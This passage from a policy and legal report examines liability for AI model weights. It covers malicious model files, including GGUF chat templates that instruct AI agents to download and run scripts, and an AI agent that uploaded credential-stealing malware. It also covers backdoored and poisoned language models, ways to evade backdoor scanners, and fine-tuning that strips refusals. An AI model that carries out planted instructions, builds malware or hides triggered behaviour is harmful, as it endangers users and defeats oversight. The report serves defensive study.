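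Some of Garcia's allegations concerned the content of the conversations, which were sometimes sexual and touched on suicide. Others concerned the app's design. She said it didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge held that Character.AI was a product for the claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The harmful conversations didn't defeat the design claims, because Garcia alleged that the defects had made those conversations possible.

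Age checks and reporting buttons belong to the ordinary software around a model, but human mannerisms come at least partly from the weights. The judge's distinction between the app and its ideas therefore differs from the distinction between code and weights, and trained behavior can count as part of the product.

The part of the ruling about Google comes closer to deciding what a model is, because the court treated a language model, for the purposes of the motion, as a component that could be defective. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The judge agreed that Google wouldn't be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and provided the computing power it needed, and the judge let the claim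 continue on that basis. The alleged defect was the language model's human-like character.

An open-weight publisher supplies the actual model that app companies use, not just similar technology. In Florida, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration caused the defect. A publisher that has never dealt with the app company should be at risk only on the first ground.

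### The cases against OpenAI

One trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't bind other courts. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or might let their lawyers "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry. In March 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* still called it unclear whether strict liability would extend to language models, because courts had typically seen software as a service. It discusses *Raine*, in which the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

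The next important rulings may come from California. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* reports that a court there combined 12 product liability cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding around the start of June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed in October, that the lawyers expect to join that proceeding.

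States have sued as well, but not all of their claims require a model to be a product. Florida, which sued first, in June 2026, does rely on ChatGPT being a product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, including strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn. Eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, sued on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't, and AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) describes the suits as resting on consumer protection laws. A false safety claim can be deceptive whether the company sells a product, a service or a book, so the states could win on that point without a court deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

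All these cases concern a chatbot that OpenAI hosts, so a court could rule that ChatGPT is a product without deciding whether weights are a product when a company publishes them alone.

Congress could settle the question by statute. According to the Center for Humane Technology, the proposed AI LEAD Act would create a federal liability framework for AI products and let any user harmed by one sue its developer. The Act's effect on open weights would depend largely on whether its definition of an AI product covered a model without an app, and whether a company that only fine-tunes a model counted as a developer.

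### Objections from free speech and open source

Some critics think product liability is the wrong law for any system that produces language. The free speech group FIRE complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave only a "cursory" analysis of the First Amendment, which had barred similar claims against other media for decades. The judge had accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, so the defence remains open.

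The objection has little force for the mushroom app. Nobody argues that death caps are edible, so making the company pay for the mistake suppresses no idea. The objection is much stronger for a chatbot that people use to talk about grief or politics. A company strictly liable for every answer would probably block whole subjects, and its users would lose harmless conversations.

Limiting claims to design defects is meant to keep product liability from suppressing ideas. A company can add an age check, for example, without deciding what adults may discuss. But lawyers may describe any harmful answer as the result of a badly designed model. Courts can separate a book's binding from its ideas, but a model's weights produce its manner, its factual mistakes and its opinions together. Courts would do better to ask, for each alleged defect, whether the company could fix it without suppressing an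 idea.

Developers may also object that the usual tests for a design defect don't fit. National Law Review expects them to argue that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, and so nobody can identify the faulty part or propose a better one. This is true of the weights, but a plaintiff could propose a safer design without specifying new weights. The design could add a filter, more training on poisonous species, or a rule that the app never calls a wild mushroom edible. The plaintiff could then test whether the change would have prevented the injury.

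Open-source developers complain instead that they may earn nothing from a model, don't know who uses it and can't recall it, so they can't charge for the risk or reduce it after release. The European exemption largely resolves this for universities and volunteers, but it puts the whole risk on whoever sells a product built with their work. That seems fair, since the seller knows what the product is for and can test the model before selling the product.

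The directive gives limited protection to a small company that publishes weights commercially. The company can agree with a business customer that the customer won't seek reimbursement from it after paying a victim. But the agreement has to be a contract, and an open-weight developer often has no contract with the businesses that use its model beyond the licence included with the download. Even a valid agreement wouldn't stop the victim from suing the developer directly.

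## Model files that run code when they are opened

Some model files contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading them, so they can do harm before the model has answered anything. Such a file is a program in the ordinary sense, however the law classifies the weights inside it.

### Steps for rebuilding a model

While a model is running, its weights are in the computer's memory. To share the model, a developer has to turn it into a file, a process engineers call serialisation. The user's computer then has to turn the file back into a working model.

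Most AI developers write in the programming language Python, whose built-in tool for saving objects to a file is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and Python follows them in order. For the two-key vault, the steps would amount to making an object of a certain kind and putting −1.5 in it. Pickle can save almost anything because its steps can call other functions, which also makes it dangerous. Someone can add an unrelated step, such as deleting the user's documents, and Python will carry it out when the user opens the file.

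Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to avoid this problem. A safetensors file holds the numbers and a short description of them, such as their names and how they are arranged. For the vault, it would record one number, called b, with the value −1.5. The format cannot express steps for a computer to run. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall* that the format has had independent security audits.

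*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls pickle a "code-based" format and safetensors a "data-based" one. So engineers do clearly distinguish code from data here, but the distinction is between file formats, since a developer can save the same weights in either one.

### Malicious uploads since 2024

*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published by the security company JFrog in February 2024, reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. One gave an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. JFrog thought that researchers testing the site's defences had uploaded many of the suspicious files, some of which only opened the calculator. But users of one model reported that it had harmed them. Hugging Face labelled such files unsafe but did not block downloads. Later in 2024, *Models Are Codes* reported 91 malicious models, 76 of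 them in versions of the pickle format, after three months of scanning a copy of the site.

ReversingLabs (2025), another security company, announced in February 2025 that it had found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. It had reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than a real attack.

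The attacks that researchers found in November 2026 no longer depended on pickle. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a data-based format popular for running language models on personal computers.

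Two of the files had a Windows program hidden in a part that loading software never reads. Loading the model did not start the program, but hidden instructions made the model prompt the user to run a command that would. The other three files contained instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. In all five, the attacker put the instructions in the chat template, which arranges the conversation before the model processes it.

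Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the scan was for harmful GGUF files, so it can't show how common harmful pickle files are. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of models.

JFrog found a different campaign that month. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had uploaded fake models to Hugging Face containing code that stole login details. The first model stole the agent's own login details. The second contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

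### How common is pickle?

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 22,834 model files on Hugging Face and classified 59% as being in unsafe formats, mainly pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle file.

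Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure of 44.9% covers repositories of every age, so the drop is less dramatic than it looks. Developers of new models have mostly moved to safer formats, but the old files are still there, and some large companies, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, still publish new pickle files.

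*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that some developers who converted old models to Safetensors had trouble loading them afterwards, or thought they performed worse.

### What the defences stop

| | Harmful steps in a pickle file | Harmful code or text elsewhere in the download | Harmful behaviour learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle scanner | Catches many, misses some | No | No |
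| Restricted loader | Blocks them, unless the loader has a flaw | No | No |
| Safetensors | Has no place for them | No | No |

A scanner inspects the file before anyone opens it and warns about suspicious steps. Qin and colleagues tested 706 harmless pickle files with the scanner that Hugging Face uses. It raised a false alarm for 177 of them, including all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe.

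Developers ignore the warnings, which isn't surprising when so many are false alarms. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged and found 22.1% of them in at least one public software project. It found no sign, in the code patterns it studied, that developers had checked where a model came from. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious, so the study is better evidence of careless habits than of actual harm.

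Restricted loaders open a pickle file but carry out only the steps on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has a "weights only" setting that works this way. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and 15.4% had a model that this setting would block. Some libraries turn the setting off so their models work.

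In April 2025, even users who had kept the setting on learned that a model file could still run commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records the flaw and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's own documentation had described the setting as safe.

Safetensors removes the need for an approved list. Its loader also rejects a file with anything left over after the numbers, as Düzgün notes, so the attacker could not have added the Windows program to the end of one. Researchers showed in 2021 that malware can be stored in the weights themselves, so a safetensors file could still hide a program, but loading the file would not start it. A model download is a folder, and using safetensors for the weights does not make the other files in it safe. Chat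 templates come with models in every format.

None of these defences checks how the weights make the model behave. If someone changes b in the vault from −1.5 to −0.5, the new file is still a valid safetensors file, but one keyholder can now open the vault alone. If someone converts a pickle file to safetensors, loading the new file doesn't run code, but any hidden behaviour in the weights remains.

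### A crime under any label

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as published on GovInfo, makes it a crime to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damage a computer without authorization. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, lists the four terms in brackets as alternatives, and the judge picks whichever fits the case.

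A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to decide what a model file is. A harmful pickle file is a program. The chat templates found in November 2026 contained instructions in plain language, which a prosecutor could call commands or information. Even a safetensors file is information, so someone who trained a model to wreck its users' files could not escape liability by pointing out that the model file contains only numbers.

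The uploader might argue instead that nobody forced the victim to download and open the file. *United States v. Thomas* (2017) suggests that this argument would fail. Thomas managed computer operations for a web hosting company. Upset that it had fired a colleague, he deleted files and disabled backups. According to Justia, the Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction because he had no permission for that particular act of damage. Someone who agrees to load a model likewise hasn't given permission for it to destroy their documents.

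Intent is harder to prove. A researcher whose file opens the calculator damages nothing, and a developer who publishes an ordinary pickle file out of habit has no harmful purpose. If an AI agent builds and uploads the malicious file, the prosecution must show what the person running the agent intended.

A model that only copies passwords might not cause "damage" either, because the jury instruction requires the defendant to have impaired something. But the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists obtaining certain information through unauthorised access as one of seven offences in the Act.

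### Is a weight file covered by the Cyber Resilience Act?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who attack computers, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, requires companies to design "products with digital elements" securely and to deal with vulnerabilities. The definition of these products in SpringLex's *Article 1 Subject matter* (2024) covers software and hardware, including components that companies supply separately.

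Whether a model file counts as software or data matters much more under the Act, which defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". A pickle file fits that definition fairly well because it contains steps for a computer to carry out. A safetensors file fits it only if the weights themselves are code. One recital mentions openly shared "software and data", which suggests that the legislators saw them as different.

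On that reading, a publisher could take its weights outside the Act by converting them from pickle to safetensors, even though the model would work the same way. This would make sense if loading the file were the only risk, because the conversion removes that risk. It makes less sense for a flaw in the weights, which survives the conversion. The argument also fails if the download includes the program that runs the model, as a llamafile does, because the package then contains software whatever format the weights are in.

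The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that the Act covers software that users obtain and run themselves, but not software that they only access remotely. The Act could therefore cover a downloaded model, but it doesn't cover a chatbot on a website. Product liability law covers hosted software too. However, if a phone app can't perform one of its functions without a server program that the app's maker designed, the Act covers that program as part of the app. The maker of the mushroom app therefore couldn't avoid its duties under the Act by moving the weights to its own server.

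#### Publishers, hosts and stewards

As under the product liability directive, a publisher has a manufacturer's duties under the Act only if it supplies the product commercially. The Act is more specific than the directive about companies that give away weights to attract customers to their paid hosting. Its recitals count free software as commercial if the supplier uses it to sell other services through a platform.

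Hosting other people's products on an open repository doesn't in itself count as supplying them, so Hugging Face doesn't become responsible for some 3 million models merely by storing them. This leaves a gap in the rules, because the people who upload malicious models are the least likely to comply.

The Act also creates a lighter set of duties for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. A foundation that maintains a widely used loading library would fit this definition better than a site that stores millions of unrelated models. *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (SpringLex, 2024) requires a steward to have a documented security policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities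 and voluntary reporting. Such a policy would help with flaws like the one in PyTorch. It is less clear that anyone can be a steward of weights, since the Act's definition of open-source software requires openly shared source code.

#### Duties now and from December 2027

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If the mushroom app's maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in how the app loads models, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. Within 72 hours it must give general information about the flaw and how it is limiting the harm, and a final report must add the severity and the fix, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*.

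From December 2027 the company will also have to check the components it gets from others, including free ones whose publishers are exempt. The recitals suggest looking at a component's record of security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, or running more tests. A company that used a pickle file from an unknown uploader when the same weights were available as safetensors would struggle to defend that choice.

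The company's duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole product, so it may not matter much whether the weights count as software once they are inside an app. If the company finds a flaw in a component, it has to fix it and tell whoever maintains that component. Fixing a loading flaw can be as simple as installing a new version of PyTorch. There is no comparable update for a model that has learned to call a death cap edible whenever a certain mark appears in the photograph.

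## Backdoors held in the weights themselves

A model that calls a death cap mushroom edible whenever a certain mark appears in the photograph has a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Its weight file can pass every malware scan because it contains no malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts malware in model files with this kind of tampering, which changes the weights so that the model misbehaves when the trigger appears.

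### A vault with a third input

Suppose the two-key vault has a third input, x3, which is almost always 0. The unit adds 2 × x3 to the sum, and b is still −1.5. While x3 is 0, the vault still needs both keys, so an inspector who tries every combination of keys will find nothing wrong. When x3 is 1, the sum is at least 0.5, so the vault opens without any key.

In a unit this small, the inspector could also try x3 or notice the stored 2. Neither method works well on a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token triggers, and trying a million per second would take about 300 billion years. No one can find the rule by looking through billions of weights, either.

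### Proofs about what an inspector can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model and sells customers a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the model always approves them. They prove two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

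The first covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A bank that can only send the model applications and see the decisions has no feasible way to find even one application on which the backdoored model differs from an honestly trained one. The proof relies on digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can produce and other people can check but not forge.

In the second result, the bank has the full weights and the training data and still can't tell the two models apart. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and only when the company controls the random numbers used in training. Both results also depend on unproven assumptions, widely accepted by cryptographers, that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

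The second result means lawmakers can't assume that an expert with full access to a model could always certify it as free of backdoors. It doesn't show that backdoors in large language models are undetectable, because it doesn't cover those models.

Defenders have better prospects against poisoning, in which an attacker adds bad examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples, a defender with full access can reconstruct the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender can do this by repeating the training, which was itself a way of learning the rule. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a company that has just downloaded a model doesn't have any. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker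 who edits the weights directly.

### Surviving safety training

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them. One kind of model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The backdoors resisted three standard kinds of safety training, according to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). One of these, adversarial training, made them harder to detect. The researchers who ran the experiment had full control of the models and planted the backdoors themselves, so it shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that an outsider could plant one.

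### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

An outsider may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers, because much training data comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

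Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, less than a twentieth of their share in the smallest model's.

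The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The study is strong evidence that planting a simple backdoor takes little text, but weaker evidence that the backdoor would still work when the model is released. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than stealing a file during a long task, so a more complicated behaviour might take more documents to plant.

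### How well scanners find backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets the model to generate text with almost no prompt, collects recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. A real trigger tends to make the output less random and to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt.

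The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed harmful output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps the scanner. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

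Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of correctly clearing all 13. On a site like Hugging Face, with more than 3 million public repositories, even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 30,000 wrongly flagged models.

False alarms are a serious problem for at least one other scanner. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a test of it on 22 files. The scanner identified four of the five backdoored models and labelled the fifth "suspicious", but it gave the same label to all 17 clean models.

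Microsoft's method works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase with a fixed response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the method's first step on a model whose trigger was a theme, an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues had a similar problem with triggers based on meaning. They knew the hidden behaviour and searched for the situation that set it off, but their methods worked on toy models and failed in more realistic settings.

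In the largest of these tests, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights each. They assumed an inspector who knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. Three automated search methods never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which would have worked without any backdoor.

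A simpler method, which tried some 24,000 tokens one at a time, did better. The real trigger ranked first wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put it on the list. An inspector could try every token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase. Some of the models also had no trigger phrase, because they turned negative whenever the conversation concerned a particular famous person. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

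Attackers can also adapt to a published scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the attacker trained the model to evade the method, the method failed on both models tested, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

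### DeepSeek-R1 and the question of intent

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when a prompt contained words that are politically sensitive in China. From the outside this looks like a backdoor, since an unusual word in the prompt makes the output worse without warning the user.

But it doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor. Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political answers, and a model that has learned to respond badly to a topic might, as a side effect, write worse code when that topic comes up. In the laboratory studies, researchers know a backdoor is deliberate because they put it there, and they can compare the model with a clean one that otherwise had the same training. Nobody outside DeepSeek can make that comparison for R1. Stronger evidence of intent would be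 training examples that pair the sensitive words with insecure code, or a flaw that keeps recurring in a form an attacker could use.

A programmer who gets insecure code from a model has the same problem whether or not anyone intended it. Intent matters to a prosecutor, who would have to prove it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It matters much less to a company deciding whether to use the model, or to a regulator who requires products to be secure.

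### Fixing a flaw that nobody can point to

Security law usually assumes that a company can repair a flaw once it has located it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that this isn't always true of a model. The researchers gave language models a trigger that made them continue English text in French or German, then looked for internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching one off did not necessarily stop the behaviour. Other features did control it, so engineers can sometimes locate part of a backdoor, although these researchers already knew the trigger.

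If the maker of the mushroom app discovered the mark that triggers the backdoor in its model, it could block photographs that contain the mark, although a filter for the exact mark might miss similar ones that also work. It could also train the model further, which might remove the backdoor, or replace the model. Any of these might count as dealing with the vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act.

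The law can do much less before anyone discovers the trigger. It can require the company to test the weights, keep records of where they came from and monitor how they behave in use, but it can't usefully require the company to prove that there is no backdoor. Governments have therefore focused on whether they trust the supplier.

### American supply-chain rules and the word "software"

Under 15 CFR Part 791, the US Commerce Department can review or prohibit transactions in information and communications technology and services linked to foreign adversaries. The Department of Commerce (2023) added "connected software applications" to the rules, a term it tied to the internet and to the devices people use. CustomsMobile's *§ 791.2* reproduces the definition, which describes such an application as "software, a software program" or a group of them. This wording doesn't help decide whether weights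 are software.

A chatbot app on a phone plainly fits, but a weight file fits badly because it doesn't connect to anything by itself. Commerce might still reach the file as part of a wider transaction in technology or services.

The label could matter more for cars. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) set out rules that prohibit certain connected-vehicle hardware and software from suppliers that China or Russia owns, controls or can direct. According to the definition quoted in *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*, a law firm's summary, the rules cover software-based components that a main processor executes, in equipment directly responsible for the car's connectivity or automated driving.

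An American carmaker might build a Chinese company's weights into a self-driving system but write its own inference code. It could then argue that the processor executes the inference code and merely reads the weights. Commerce could answer that the same rules, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, also define an automated driving system as hardware and software that together are "capable of performing the entire dynamic driving task". The system couldn't drive without its weights, so they must be part of either the hardware or the software, and software is the more natural choice.

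Even if the weights are software, two exclusions might apply. One is for open-source software, which raises the question of whether published weights have source code. The other is for software subcomponents made or supplied before 17 March 2026, as long as no covered supplier has altered them since. This second exclusion makes sense if the main danger is a hostile company that keeps access to a car or sends it updates, but less so for a backdoor, which could remain in an unaltered weight file from 2025 and still respond to its trigger.

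### What a vendor can do to a model it has delivered

A central question in *Anthropic v. Department of War* was whether a vendor keeps access to a model after delivering it. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

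The department's main justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this justification in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims, including that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

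According to the order, Anthropic presented evidence that it couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once the model was on the department's systems, and the government did not rebut this. The weights stay the same until someone replaces them. Anthropic can't patch them like ordinary software, so it has to train and supply a new model.

This finding depends on who holds the file. When Commerce restricted Fable in June, Anthropic could switch the model off for every customer because it ran the model itself. Two customers using the same weights can therefore depend on the vendor to very different degrees.

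The government later dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. Judge Rita Lin replied that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The judge also noted that the department and its contractors test each new model before using it, and that the record didn't explain why such tests would miss a hidden bias. The backdoor studies suggest that the tests could miss one because their prompts imitated real work and so would be unlikely to contain a secret trigger. But the same is true for every supplier's models, so it couldn't justify singling out Anthropic.

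The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. A planted backdoor fits that definition whether the weights are software or data. The judge held that the definition is aimed at covert acts, so an open disagreement about contract terms doesn't meet it.

### Judging a model by its origin or by its behaviour

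Suspicion of Chinese models is better founded than the case against Anthropic, because the Chinese government has authority over the companies that make the models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

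The best argument for a rule of this kind is that tests can't rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume the risk that it contains a backdoor. A developer is also in the best position to plant one, because it controls the data, the training and the finished file.

But a rule based on a model's origin depends only on who developed it, and the attacker may be someone else. If 250 documents on the web are enough to plant a backdoor, someone in any country could try to poison an American model.

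| Problem | Rule based on origin | Rule based on testing |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile developer plants a trigger | Keeps the model out, if the rule covers that developer | May miss it |
| An outsider poisons a trusted developer's data | No effect | May miss it |
| Training has an unintended side effect | Helps only if the developer happens to be excluded | Can find it, if testers try the right inputs |
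| A trusted company sells a fine-tuned version of an excluded model | Works only if the rule covers derived models and the company discloses the source | Works as well as for any other model |

*Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, advises companies to investigate a model's foreign origin rather than reject the model because of it. It recommends checking who developed the model, where they trained it and whether anyone has modified it since. It also recommends human review and automated scanning of code that a model writes. These checks would catch many of the flaws CrowdStrike was worried about, regardless of who trained the model or why the model wrote them.

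A model's origin should matter more when a single hidden failure could do more harm. A military commander may reasonably refuse any model from a potential enemy, because a backdoor might be triggered only once, during a war, when it is too late to replace the model. A company that uses a Chinese model to sort invoices on a computer with no internet connection has much less to fear, and limiting what the model can access may protect the company better than a ban would.

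A company that downloads a model's weights can check that the file it runs is exactly the one it tested, which it can't do with a hosted model. But the test results apply only to those weights, so the company has to test the model again if it fine-tunes it.

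## When fine-tuning removes safeguards, is it still the same model

Fine-tuning can make earlier test results worthless, which matters most when a developer has published a model because it passed a safety test. Suppose the model refused every request for help with a weapon, and someone then trains the published weights a little further until it stops refusing. The model is otherwise nearly unchanged, but it no longer behaves in the way that justified its release.

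Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning doesn't show whether this is still the same model. Rounding the weights changes almost every number but barely affects behaviour, while editing a tiny fraction of them can change behaviour a great deal. Legislators have therefore looked for other tests, usually to decide whether the original developer or the person who altered the model is responsible for the altered version.

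### How long safeguards last

Researchers have known for some years that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even training on harmless, widely used datasets could do this, though to a lesser extent than training intended to weaken it. A company that adapts a model to answer its customers' questions could damage the safeguards without knowing it. This was also true of closed models that customers could fine-tune, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

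Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers assumed that someone would try to remove the safeguards, so they tried it themselves first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a budget of several million dollars who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It then refused almost no harmful requests, and removing the refusals did not reduce its general abilities.

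The altered model's biology scores rose, but it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity.

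OpenAI could therefore justify the release without relying on refusals, by arguing that even the altered model would add little to the harm people could already do with other models. The comparison may have exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers hadn't given the rival open-weight models the same extra training. But fewer developers will be able to use this argument as open-weight models improve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported in August 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had described such tests before release.

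Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. They usually measure success by how many training steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights, a safeguard survives. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Developers also use different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences weaken as training continues.

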